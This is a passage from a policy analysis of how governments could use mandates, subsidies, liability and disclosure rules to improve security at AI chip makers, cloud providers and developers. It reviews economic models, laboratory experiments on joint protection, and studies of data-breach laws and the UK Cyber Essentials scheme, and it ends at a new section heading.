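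Naghizadeh and Liu found the same problem in weakest-link groups above a certain size, although smaller groups can have all three properties. They compared two well-known schemes that achieve the best investment. The first guarantees that firms want to join but may need outside money. The second always balances its budget, but some firms may prefer to leave. In one set of simulations, both schemes came closer to having all three properties when firms depended less on each other, but there was also less to gain from a scheme in those cases.

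An industry scheme that is both voluntary and self-funding may therefore be unable to provide enough security. A government could make up the shortfall or make membership compulsory. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, mention a milder form of compulsion, which is to let only members do business with the government.

The proof applies to protection from which nobody can be excluded. A chip maker can charge more for chips with better-protected firmware, and only customers who pay will get them. Ordinary contracts may then achieve much of what a government scheme would. People who don't pay are harder to exclude from the benefits of open-source code review or published research on a new kind of attack, so the case for spending public money on these is stronger.

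### Rules and subsidies in models of AI safety

Three models apply these policy tools to AI companies. All three concern the harm an AI system causes through bad behaviour or accidents, not protection from theft, so their results apply to security only where it works the same way as safety.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak rule can make a product less safe. In the paper, one company creates a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The creator brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can add more. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product, and each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The table gives the paper's numerical example, with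 revenue split evenly and safety measured in arbitrary units.

| Rule | Safety added by creator | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final product must reach 0.49 (binds the specialist only) | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Creator must reach 0.5 and specialist must reach 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

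Without a rule, the creator invests in safety because the specialist will add only 0.25 whatever the creator does. The minimum of 0.49 forces the specialist to make up any shortfall or leave the market, so the creator can add nothing and still sell a product with a safety of 0.49. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in their model, there is always a minimum just below the level the companies would reach anyway that lowers safety, provided both companies get a share of the revenue. A minimum at or above that level cannot lower safety.

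Rules on both companies can double safety and raise the profits of each. The companies could not reach this outcome by agreement, because once the creator had invested, the specialist would gain by cutting its own investment. This resembles the two-firm game at $260 million, where each firm gains from a mandate that also binds the other.

Tsoy did not find the backfiring effect in a model with several competing customers and a fuller account of how they bargain over fees. A minimum standard for the AI provider or its customers leaves total safety investment unchanged or raises it. A strict standard also cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market or lead customers to stop using AI. Fines for accidents similarly raise investment and cut profits. Subsidies can raise both, but someone has to pay for them. These results probably overstate the benefits of mandates by assuming perfect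 enforcement, and understate them by leaving out catastrophic risks.

The model also shows that subsidising the AI provider can leave total safety unchanged, even though the provider may underinvest. As long as its customers are also paying for safety training, they cut back enough to offset anything extra the provider does. The government would then have to subsidise the customers to raise total safety. If the customers have already stopped investing, a subsidy to the provider does raise it.

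Both models assume that one company can make up for another's neglect. A customer can often retrain a model that gives bad answers, but a cloud provider cannot rebuild a chip with a hidden flaw. The provider may be able to limit the damage by watching its network for tampering. To the extent that it can, a weak rule for cloud providers could let chip makers do less, and a subsidy for chip makers could let cloud providers do less. Where a provider cannot compensate for a flawed chip, a rule on the provider will not fix the flaw, so the government has to deal with the chip maker.

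The third model, from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), covers developers racing to build a powerful system. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts all of them. Developers can therefore spend a subsidy on performance instead of safety. In the model, however, a large enough subsidy to one developer brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can win while maintaining a high level of safety.

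Smaller subsidies can increase the danger. If safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance improves, a developer with cheaper computing power may build a stronger but less safe system. In one of the paper's examples with such a steep trade-off, halving the price of computing power for either developer or both was worse than no subsidy.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the large subsidy. First, Jensen and colleagues assume that the prize for winning is fixed, so the leader gains nothing from improving its system further once its rivals have fallen behind. A real developer would probably want to keep improving it. Second, the government would have to choose one company and put the others out of contention. The claims also rest on solving the model by computer for many sets of values, because it was too complex for proofs.

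The problem with smaller subsidies does apply to security. Developers can use cheap computing power to build a better model or a safer one, as they can the cheap electricity that Thiergart suggested offering to firms that reach a certain security level. Such a subsidy improves security only through the condition attached to it. A payment for a security audit is harder to divert, but the developer may then spend less of its own money on audits.

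### Liability

If courts could trace every breach to its source and make the responsible firm pay for all the harm it added, an unprotected firm in the two-firm game with an unprotected neighbour would expect to lose $200 million from attacks on itself and to owe its neighbour $80 million. It would therefore buy protection at $260 million without a subsidy or mandate. If each breach also cost outsiders $500 million, the firm would buy protection at any price up to $420 million, which is also the price above which protecting both firms is no longer worthwhile for society.

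Real courts would have trouble doing this because the cause of damage is difficult to determine, as Naghizadeh and Liu note in their 2013 paper. If victims could prove the source only half of the time, the firm would pay no more than $300 million for protection. Proving the source would be particularly hard when a model is stolen. The thief copies the model and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. A hospital attacked with the copy may not know which model the attackers used or where they got it.

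Full compensation can also make victims less careful. A developer that could recover every loss from its cloud provider would have less reason to look for a secure one.

A due-care rule makes a firm pay only if its protection was below a required level when the breach happened. Firms then know how to avoid liability, and officials need to examine only those that have suffered a breach. But somebody has to decide what level was sufficient, which takes much the same knowledge as writing a mandate. Strict liability makes the firm pay however careful it was. The court then has to establish only the damage and its source, and the firm, which knows its own costs, decides how much protection to buy.

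### What the government would need to know

Naghizadeh and Liu point out that a mandate works only if the authority can monitor firms accurately and credibly threaten to punish them. In the two-firm game, if protection costs $260 million, a firm whose neighbour complies would save $60 million a year by secretly going unprotected. If inspectors check one firm in ten each year, the fine must exceed $600 million to deter this. If protection costs $400 million, cheating saves $200 million and the fine must exceed $2 billion. A subsidy for security measures also requires inspections, since a firm could take the money and skip the work.

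The government could instead pay firms a bonus for every year without a breach. This avoids having to inspect their defences, but it also rewards firms that fail to detect a breach or keep quiet about one.

Inspectors may be able to see what firms do without knowing what it costs them. Suppose the government knows only that protection costs both firms $150 million, $260 million or $400 million, with equal probability. It can impose a mandate or offer just over $80 million to one firm and just over $60 million to the other. The table shows the gain to society compared with doing nothing. It leaves out the subsidy itself, which only moves money from taxpayers to firms.

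| Price of protection per firm | Mandate, no harm to outsiders | Subsidy, no harm to outsiders | Mandate, $500m of outside harm per breach | Subsidy, $500m of outside harm per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $260m | +$40m | +$40m | +$320m | +$320m |
| $400m | −$240m | 0 | +$40m | 0 |
| Average | −$67m | +$13m | +$120m | +$107m |

The subsidy lets firms decline when protection turns out to be expensive. This is an advantage if a breach would harm only the firms, because the mandate would force them to waste money, but a disadvantage if outsiders have a lot to lose. If each breach did $5 billion of harm to outsiders, declining at a price of $400 million would cost society more than $2.5 billion a year. Uncertainty about costs is therefore a reason to prefer subsidies for protecting commercial secrets and mandates for protecting models that could do great harm. The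 subsidy also has poor additionality in this example, because at a price of $150 million both firms would have invested anyway and would still collect $140 million.

A mandate can also make a firm spend money on the wrong measures. Gordon and colleagues modelled firms with fixed security budgets. If a firm already divides its budget well, forcing it to spend more on one item makes it less secure. A developer that had to build stronger fences, for example, might cut back on checking its staff. If the firm divides its budget badly, the rule helps only if the government can tell where the mistake is. A rule has a better chance of improving security when the firm can increase its budget.

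The executives in the same study said that cost sharing, grants and tax incentives would do most to make their firms spend more, and that technical assistance and priority in government contracting would do little. This is some evidence that money matters more to firms than other kinds of support, but executives have an obvious interest in recommending grants, and their answers do not show how much protection a grant would add.

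### Losses larger than the firm

Liability is also a much weaker incentive when the damage exceeds what a firm can pay. Suppose a stolen model could do $50 billion of damage to outsiders, and its developer could pay $5 billion before going bankrupt. A safeguard that lowers the annual chance of theft by one percentage point prevents $500 million of expected harm a year but saves the developer only $50 million in expected damages. If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, liability alone does not give the developer enough reason to buy it. Higher awards would make no difference because the developer could not pay them.

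A mandate or subsidy takes effect before a theft, so it does not depend on whether the developer could pay for the damage afterwards. But fines for breaking a mandate, like damages, are limited by what the company can pay. A company with little money may ignore a $2 billion fine, so a regulator might have to threaten to close the site instead.

The government could also require developers to carry insurance, so that the insurer's money would be available for compensation as well as the developer's. Naghizadeh and Liu describe two familiar problems with insurance. The firms at greatest risk are the keenest to buy it, and firms may take less care once they have it. Insurers can respond by inspecting their customers and basing the terms on what they find, which would give them some of the work of a regulator. But an insurer can go bankrupt too, and would probably limit how much it would pay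 for any one theft. Liability with compulsory insurance is therefore better suited to leaks of customers' data, for which companies and insurers can usually afford to pay compensation, than to the theft of a model that could cause a disaster.

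## Laboratory experiments on joint protection

Economists test models like these by having volunteers, mostly students, play simplified versions of the games for small sums of money. An experimenter can change the price of protection while holding everything else constant, which a government cannot do with AI firms.

### Games with a shared risk of loss

Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, studied a game with two stable outcomes, one secure and one not, like the two-firm game at $190 million. Players often failed to reach the secure outcome when they chose simultaneously, but did better when they could decide for themselves who moved first. They also invested together more often when each player's own investment could prevent the largest single threat it faced. This condition holds for a developer that worries mostly about careless staff,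 but not for one that worries mostly about tampered firmware.

In *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009) tested a prisoner's dilemma, like the two-firm game at $260 million. They put 520 people, most of them undergraduates, into anonymous pairs for matches of ten rounds, with a new partner for each match. More than half played exactly eight matches. Each player started a match with 300 talers, worth $30, but only one randomly chosen pair per session received its winnings.

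Protection cost each player 12 talers a round. In the version with certain losses, each player lost 10 talers if one player was unprotected and 16 if both were. A player therefore saved 2 talers by not paying when the partner paid, and 6 when the partner did not. Yet both were better off if they each paid 12 talers than if they each lost 16. In the other versions, a random draw decided whether a loss occurred, and Kunreuther and colleagues set the size of the loss so that the average stayed about the same.

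| Chance that one unprotected player causes a loss | Size of the loss, in talers | Share of decisions to pay for protection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 (16 if neither pays) | 57% |
| 60% | 19 | 41% |
| 40% | 25 | 31% |
| 20% | 50 | 26% |

People paid more than twice as often when a loss was certain as when it was large but had a 20% chance of happening. The difference between the 40% and 20% versions could be due to chance. Part of the reason people paid less often when losses were random is that they reacted to their luck as well as to their partner. When neither player had paid, the odds that a player would pay in the next round were 48% higher if a loss had occurred than if it had not.

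This is discouraging for AI security, where successful attacks are probably rarer than one in five and a developer may not notice that somebody has copied its weights. A firm that doesn't notice a loss won't be prompted to invest by it, as these players were. But none of the players faced ruin, and Kunreuther and colleagues thought that risk aversion might matter more when losses are rare and very large. They left that case to later experiments.

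### A direct test of security subsidies

In *Interdependent security experiments*, Shafran (2010) tested subsidies on 95 students at the University of Colorado. In each of 15 rounds, a player received 30 cents and might lose 24. In the groups without a subsidy, each of the seven players chose whether to buy protection for 4 cents. An unprotected player's chance of a loss fell from 40% if nobody else paid to 28% if all six others did, while a protected player's chance fell from 38% to 8%. Protection therefore did very little for a player who bought it alone, and on average it was worth its price only if at least five of the other six players bought it too. Each player could expect to end a round with 24.1 cents if everyone paid and 20.4 cents if nobody did.

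Shafran tested two ways of spending public money. Some groups could buy protection at half price, so a player needed three protected neighbours instead of five. In other groups, two of the seven members had free protection. Only five students played in these groups, because Shafran built the other two members into the odds. The table is based on Shafran's results, with those two members counted as protected.

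| | No subsidy | Half price for all | Free protection for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of members with protection | 37% | 63% | 59% |
| Total subsidy over all rounds | None | $6.58 | $6.00 |
| Extra cases of protection, compared with no subsidy | | About 135 | About 118 |
| Subsidy per extra case | | 4.9 cents | 5.1 cents |

For each extra case of protection, both subsidies cost more than the 4 cents charged for the protection itself, because much of the money went to players who would have paid for protection anyway. At half price, players bought protection 329 times, and they would probably have bought it about 194 times without the subsidy, so only about two-fifths of the subsidised purchases were additional. The two subsidies were about equally cost-effective, and neither brought most groups to full protection.

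Shafran gave two of the seven members free protection to encourage the other five to buy it. Their purchase rate rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points, which may be due to chance. This is weak evidence against tipping, however, because two protected members were too few to make protection worthwhile for the rest. In the model, Shafran would have had to protect five members before the last two gained from buying their own protection. A government that subsidised too few firms could get the same weak response.

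The students also did not behave as the model predicts. It has two stable outcomes, in which either everybody pays for protection or nobody does, but groups reached one of them in only about 3% of rounds. Unprotected players were 9 percentage points more likely to pay after suffering a loss, but no more likely to pay after a round in which protection would have been the better choice.

Shafran suspected that the game was harder because players had to weigh a certain cost against a chance of loss. In some later rounds, protection was free but came with worse odds, which kept the expected payoffs the same. Groups reached one of the two stable outcomes in 10% of those rounds. The share fell to 4% when players had to pay for protection again.

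Shafran compared two subsidies with each other but did not compare them with a fine or a minimum requirement. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested subsidies and fines for later experiments but tested neither. Their results suggest that encouragement alone will leave many players unprotected when each gains by not paying for protection.

### Weakest links and temporary bonuses

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic weakest-link experiment, in which everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. It had seven groups of 14 to 16 people, according to a summary in *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004). By the tenth round, the lowest effort in every group was the minimum possible, and 72% of the players had chosen that level. Small groups do far better. Pairs almost always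 reach the highest effort within ten rounds, and groups of three also do well.

Brandts and Cooper tested whether money could reverse such a collapse. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland played the employees of a firm, in groups of four that stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, each student chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Students received 200 pesetas, lost 5 for each hour of their own effort, and earned a bonus for each hour worked by the group member who worked least. 500 pesetas were worth a dollar or a euro.

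The bonus started at 6 pesetas an hour. If all four students worked 40 hours, each earned 240 pesetas, but a student who worked 40 hours while a colleague worked none earned nothing. If the whole group was working zero hours, a student who tried ten gave up 50 pesetas for certain and would end up only 10 pesetas ahead if all the others followed. Trying was worthwhile only if the student thought each of the other three was at least 94% likely to do the same. Over the first ten rounds, the lowest effort in a group was zero 71% of the time.

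Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 pesetas, with about ten groups in each version of the experiment. Effort rose, and a small increase worked as well as a large one. A break in play without a higher bonus had no such effect. They concluded that the increase worked mainly as a signal. Every student knew that the others had received it too, which gave them an opportunity to raise their effort at the same time. The increase was less effective after ten more rounds at low effort, but it still helped.

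Some of the groups that had received 14 pesetas later received only 10, or went back to 6. Their effort hardly changed. If AI firms behaved the same way, a government could pay for better security for a few years and then stop.

Whether firms would keep their protection after a subsidy ended would depend on its price. Even at the original bonus, a student in a hard-working group who cut ten hours saved 50 pesetas but lost 60, so high effort was worth keeping up once the group had reached it. In the two-firm game, protection at $190 million is also worth keeping once both firms have it, but at $260 million a firm would gain by dropping it as soon as the subsidy ended.

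Firms that deal with each other repeatedly might keep paying for protection for longer. When losses were certain, the experienced pairs in Kunreuther and colleagues' experiment reduced their payments only gradually until the eighth round. Payments dropped sharply in the last two rounds, when a partner had little time left to retaliate.

Brandts and Cooper's evidence that the gain lasts also covers only ten rounds after the cut, played in the same sitting by a few groups. Their bonus rewarded the whole group's result. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to pay every data centre that holds a copy of a model's weights according to the security of the worst one. An ordinary subsidy pays each firm for its own spending, so it may not give firms the same confidence that the others will act.

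### Whether players can see each other's choices

The students in those groups could see how hard every colleague had worked. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations*, tested how much this mattered, using 39 groups in a similar game. After each round, about half of the groups saw everyone's effort, and the rest saw only the lowest effort.

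When the bonus rose from 6 to 10 pesetas, effort jumped both in groups where students could see everyone's effort and in groups where they could see only the minimum. It then kept rising in the first kind of group and stalled in the second. Students who had worked harder than their group's minimum usually reduced their effort in the next round, but the average reduction was 75% larger when they could see only the minimum. Those students could not tell whether one colleague or all three were holding the group back. In groups where the bonus started at 10 pesetas and fell to 6, effort held up afterward whether or not students could see each other's choices.

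Seeing a partner's choices did not raise protection in Kunreuther and colleagues' experiment. In the versions with random losses, players paid for protection 31% of the time when they could see what their partner had done, and 35% when they learned only whether they had suffered a loss. Those who saw their partner pay were more likely to pay in return, but they also saw when the partner had not paid. The effect probably differs from that in weakest-link groups because seeing a colleague's effort there makes one's own effort look safer, while in a prisoner's dilemma it reveals a chance to free ride.

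AI firms' security levels are mostly not public, so a developer is much like a student in an experiment who cannot see the colleagues' effort. A government could have firms report their levels to each other, which should help most where protection is worthwhile for each firm once the others have it. Attackers could use a public list to choose targets, which is a reason to keep the reports confidential. Lawyers might still advise a firm to say as little as possible, since a written admission of weak security could be used against it in court after a breach.

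### From students to chip makers, clouds and developers

In some respects the experiments probably make cooperation look harder than it is for firms. The students in Kunreuther and colleagues' pairs were anonymous, and Brandts and Cooper left out communication and trust-building to test the effect of money alone. AI firms can talk to their suppliers and write security requirements into contracts. Only a few firms make leading chips or train leading models, and small groups did well in the weakest-link games. But a developer that places its weights with a dozen hosts is more like van Huyck and colleagues' large groups than a pair of students.

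In other respects, the experiments made joint protection easier than it would be in the AI compute supply chain. Shafran, Kunreuther and colleagues, and Brandts and Cooper all gave every player in a group the same costs and stakes, so the results don't show whether a temporary bonus would get a chip maker to invest in security when it has less to lose than its customers. The students also knew the exact odds or payoffs, which no AI firm does, and their losses came from a random draw rather than an attacker looking for the easiest target.

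Firms can also anticipate a subsidy. The students in Brandts and Cooper's experiment did not know what the next bonus would be, so they could not plan around it. A cloud provider that expects the government to pay for better security next year has a reason to postpone work it would otherwise have done this year. It can also lobby for the payments to continue, which would make a temporary subsidy hard to end.

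Also, no bystander lost money when the students went unprotected, so the experiments don't show whether players would pay to protect outsiders such as the hospital.

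## Statistical studies of security rules and incentives

Changes in the law let researchers study real firms, which have more at stake than students in a laboratory. In 2003, California began requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches, and other states copied its law from 2005 onward. Researchers can compare how firms changed over the same period in states with and without a new law. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere at once, such as a new kind of attack. The result can still be wrong if something else changed only in the states that passed the law. Most of the firms in these studies are shops, hospitals and small businesses rather than AI companies.

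### Duties to disclose breaches

A disclosure law makes a breach more expensive for a firm without specifying how much protection it must buy. The firm has to notify its customers and may lose some of them. Customers who are notified can also close accounts or freeze their credit.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used the identity thefts that consumers reported to the US Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. They estimated that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. A working version of the paper gave an estimate of 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. Stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than weaker ones.

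However, the reports covered all identity theft, including theft that began with a lost wallet. Breaches at companies caused at most 35% of the known cases. If the laws affected only those cases, they would have had to prevent about 17% of them to lower the total by 6%. Either the laws worked better than the 6% figure suggests, or other factors affected the estimate.

The study also can't separate the effects of what firms did from those of what their customers did. Few customers seem to have done much, though that doesn't prove that firms improved their security. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

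Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, used records from the Internet Archive to work out how old the web server software was at 213,810 US companies. When someone visits a website, the server usually sends back the name and version of its software, and the Archive has stored many of these replies. Older software is riskier because attackers have had time to learn its flaws.

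The test of California's law used firms with local customers, such as restaurants and clinics, because a restaurant in Ohio had no reason to respond to the law. The law led California firms that used Apache, a free web server, to run software about ten days newer than they otherwise would have. The average age was 19 months, so this was an improvement of 1.7%. The estimate rose to 2.7% when firms that hid their version were assumed to run the latest one. Firms that used Microsoft's server showed no significant change, but those servers reveal only major versions, so small updates would not have appeared in the data.

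Ten days probably made little difference to security. In data from 2005 to 2018, Murciano-Goroff found that sites with older software were more likely to suffer a publicised hack. If the correlation is causal, making software 1.7% newer lowers the odds of a hack by only about 0.3%. Firms may also have responded in ways that can't be seen from their web servers, such as encrypting their databases.

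Murciano-Goroff reports a stronger response among firms with more than 250 employees, which would matter for AI because the leading companies are large. But the estimates are weak evidence about size, because they show both smaller and larger firms responding more than firms as a whole did.

The response may be modest partly because bad publicity costs firms less than lawmakers expected. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) reports no fall in revenue after a US retailer disclosed a breach. Romanosky and colleagues mention TJ Maxx, which reported $178 million in costs from a breach of more than 47 million customer records. A year later, its quarterly profit was up 47%.

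Other studies do find that firms spent more on security. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* reports that firms became more likely to increase cybersecurity investment after the laws. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* finds that investment rose among firms that faced stricter laws or a higher risk of a breach. Researchers disagree about whether breaches became rarer. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* finds no decrease in the number or size of breaches. Firms may have spent the money badly, or they may have detected more of the breaches that occurred, which would hide an improvement.

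An average across states can also hide which parts of a law work. Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, notes that the laws differ in who can enforce them, whether firms must also tell regulators, and how likely harm must be before firms have to tell anyone. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) suggests that governments may need to check whether firms comply. According to Murciano-Goroff, the same review found that laws that cap civil penalties reduced identity theft more. A cap may make firms more willing to disclose a breach, but it also gives them less reason to prevent one.

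### An exemption that rewarded encryption

Many states excused firms from notifying customers if the lost data was encrypted, and so unreadable without a key. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied the effect of this exemption on 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008. Some of the state laws did not apply to hospitals, which let Miller and Tucker check whether the exemption itself caused hospitals to adopt encryption. If it did, it should have had no effect where hospitals didn't have to notify anyone.

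| Hospitals | Used encryption before the law | Used encryption after the law | Change, from unrounded figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law applied, full exemption for encrypted data | 38% | 52% | +13 points |
| Law applied, no full exemption | 50% | 54% | +4 points |
| Law did not apply to hospitals, full exemption | 47% | 54% | +8 points |
| Law did not apply to hospitals, no full exemption | 50% | 58% | +7 points |

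Where the law applied, encryption rose by about nine points more with the exemption than without it, but the exemption made almost no difference elsewhere. This is fairly good evidence that hospitals responded to the incentive.

A hospital with encryption was 0.4 percentage points more likely to have a publicised breach in a given year, compared with an average risk of 1.9%. Hospitals with more valuable data might both buy encryption and suffer more breaches, so Miller and Tucker also estimated the effect of encryption that hospitals adopted because of the exemption. This estimate was larger, at 1.5 points. The increase came mainly from lost equipment and fraud by staff, and Miller and Tucker suggest that people became careless once they believed the data was safe. In one case, a thief stole a nurse's laptop with the records of 28,400 patients, and the nurse had kept the username and password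 with it.

The main weakness is that a lost laptop counts as a breach whether or not anybody can read the data on it. Encryption may therefore have reduced the harm even though the count rose. Volunteers collected the cases largely from news reports, which miss breaches that never became public. The hospital survey asked only whether a hospital used encryption, not how much of its data it encrypted.

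A similar exemption for AI developers could have the same result. If a law excused a developer from liability for the theft of encrypted model weights, the developer would have a strong reason to encrypt them but less reason to guard the keys or watch the staff who hold them.

### Voluntary and compelled spending

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, studied whether the results of a hospital's security spending depend on when and why it spends. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* gives the sample as 2,386 US hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested before a breach had lower rates of later breaches than hospitals that invested in response to one, and their spending was more cost-effective. The benefit was larger at the state level, which is consistent with one hospital's protection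 also helping others. Early investment was less effective when outside pressure prompted it than when hospitals chose it voluntarily.

This comparison is a weak argument against mandates, partly because it is not an experiment. A hospital that invests before it has to is probably well run in other ways, which would lower its breach rate even if the investment did nothing. A mandate also mostly affects organisations that would otherwise have spent little. They may get less from each dollar than voluntary investors do, but still be safer than they would have been without the mandate.

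Some required security spending may also be for show. US law requires hospitals to maintain a minimum level of security, and Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) argue that some adopt security practices symbolically, without making them part of daily work. Those hospitals get a different return from the same investment than hospitals that use the practices daily. An inspector who checks only whether a cloud provider owns a monitoring system would have trouble telling whether the provider's staff routinely use it.

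### Certification and the firms that choose it

Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, certifies organisations that apply five groups of technical controls against common internet attacks. The basic certificate relies on a self-assessment that an outside body verifies, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

A minister said in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without a certificate. But The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that fewer than 1% of eligible UK organisations held one. The few that choose to certify probably differ from the rest in ways that could also affect their claims.

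Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, and that certification has no effect on either. If all the certified firms are careful and 90% of the others are careless, the claim rate is 1% among certified firms and 9.1% among the rest. Selection alone would then make certified firms 89% less likely to claim. The real figure probably reflects both the controls and the kind of firms that choose them, in unknown proportions.

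The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites a 2015 study in which the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. None were mitigated without the controls. Because the study tested the controls themselves, its results don't depend on which firms choose to certify. The study doesn't show how consistently ordinary firms apply the controls, or how many attacks would have succeeded.

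The evaluation itself relied mostly on opinions. It surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one. Of the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations that had never had a certificate were about as confident in their own understanding of security, which the evaluation attributes partly to overconfidence. Asked whether certification had reduced incidents among their suppliers, 8% of users had noticed a reduction and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

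Evidence from firms that certify because somebody else requires it is more persuasive than the insurance figure, since those firms did not select themselves. *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that security incidents fell by about 80% after a large wealth management company asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to obtain the Cyber Essentials Plus certificate. The NCSC gives no comparison with similar businesses that did not certify, so the figure would overstate the effect of certification if incidents were already falling or the company made other changes at the same time.

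The evaluation is more informative about how to get firms to join. The most common main reason users gave for first obtaining a certificate was that government contracts required it (35%). Procurement conditions can therefore change what firms do, at least when they are cheap to meet.

### Evidence on subsidies

None of these studies measures how a grant, voucher or tax credit changes what a firm spends on security. Causal evidence on such subsidies appears thin, and there is no good estimate of how much security spending they add at AI firms or similar companies.

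The extra security investment that a grant causes is hard to measure because firms that apply already care about security. Comparing them with firms that did not apply would repeat the selection problem with Cyber Essentials. A government could learn more by awarding some grants by lottery, or by comparing applicants that narrowly qualified with those that narrowly missed out.

The encryption exemption provides the closest estimate of how many recipients acted because of an incentive. After the laws took effect, 52% of the hospitals that could use the exemption had encryption, and the exemption accounted for about nine percentage points of that. Roughly one in six of the hospitals with encryption therefore had it because of the incentive. The others already had it or would probably have adopted it anyway, but they received the same legal benefit. The share could be quite different for a cash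 subsidy toward an expensive measure that few firms would buy on their own, because this incentive was an exemption from a legal duty, and encryption was cheap and already spreading.

A subsidy becomes expensive when most buyers would have bought the safeguard without it. If the government pays half the price of each safeguard and only one in six purchases happens because of the subsidy, each extra safeguard costs the public three times its full price.

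DSIT's evaluation also suggests low additionality for basic controls, since users thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without becoming certified. However, this finding is about certification rather than funding, and firms may overstate what they would have done.

The HITECH Act of 2009 committed $19 billion to promoting electronic patient records, and hospitals could receive payments by attesting that they met certain standards. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) studied whether attestation affected data breaches and found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. The payments were mainly for adopting electronic records, so this is weak evidence about subsidies for security itself, but it suggests that a government should not assume a condition on a payment will stop a dishonest employee.

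### Breaches that nobody counts

Researchers can count only the breaches that somebody discovers and reports, and a security rule can change both the number of breaches and the share that is reported. Suppose a group of firms suffers 100 breaches a year and reports 30 of them. A new rule reduces breaches to 80, but firms get better at detection and now report 60% of them. Reported breaches rise from 30 to 48 although actual breaches have fallen by a fifth.

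Disclosure laws are designed to increase the number of breaches reported. Romanosky and colleagues avoided this effect by counting identity thefts instead, since victims can notice a strange bill even if the firm never finds the breach. Miller and Tucker repeated their analysis without 39 cases that came from official state databases, and the main result held. Murciano-Goroff measured a precaution instead of breaches.

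Identity theft has no close counterpart in AI, because no customer receives an unfamiliar bill when someone steals model weights. A spy agency that steals weights has every reason to keep it secret, a developer that notices the theft may also keep quiet, and an intelligence service that detects it may say nothing to protect its sources. The state laws in these studies covered personal information, such as a name with a Social Security number, so the theft of weights alone would not have triggered them.

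Better disclosure would help but would not solve the problem, because there are so few developers. Suppose ten developers each have a 20% chance of losing a model's weights in a year, and a mandate cuts that chance to 10%. The expected number of thefts would fall from ten in the five years before the mandate to five in the five years after it. Even if every theft became public, that drop would not be strong evidence that the mandate worked. If the mandate had no effect and 15 thefts fell at random into the two periods, the first period would contain ten or more about 15% of the time. If only one theft in five became public, researchers would be comparing two cases with one.

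### What carries over to firms that face state attackers

The evidence is mostly about weak attackers and careless staff. DSIT describes Cyber Essentials as protection against common attacks that use readily available tools, which corresponds roughly to SL1 and part of SL2 on RAND's scale. Miller and Tucker's data contain only eight cases of hacking, too few to analyse separately. Updating a web server closes known flaws, but a state agency may have found others that nobody has fixed. A rule that halved common breaches might therefore do nothing to stop a state stealing a model.

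The findings about how firms respond to incentives carry over better, because they depend less on who is attacking. Hospitals adopted the control that the law rewarded, and British firms obtained the certificate that their customers required, but there is much less evidence that either group became harder to breach. This gap between compliance and security could be wider for protection against states, because much of what matters at SL4 and SL5, such as detecting a patient insider, is hard for an inspector to see.

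A government that wanted better evidence could hire skilled testers to try to steal a protected file that stands in for the weights. It could test every firm before a requirement or subsidy began, introduce the policy at some firms earlier than at others, and then test them all again. This would measure security directly, without waiting for a real theft or relying on a firm to admit one. The tests would show only whether a firm could stop attackers as capable as the testers. A team with a few months and a few million dollars could reveal a good deal about whether a firm meets SL3, but not much about whether it could stop an operation with 1,000 people and a $1 billion budget.

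## Case studies of security that governments ordered or paid for

Governments have already tried many of these policy tools in other industries. Those programmes show what the work cost, how long it took, who checked it and how much remained unfinished. Few had a comparison group, so it is seldom clear whether they reduced attacks.

### Compliance regimes in other US industries

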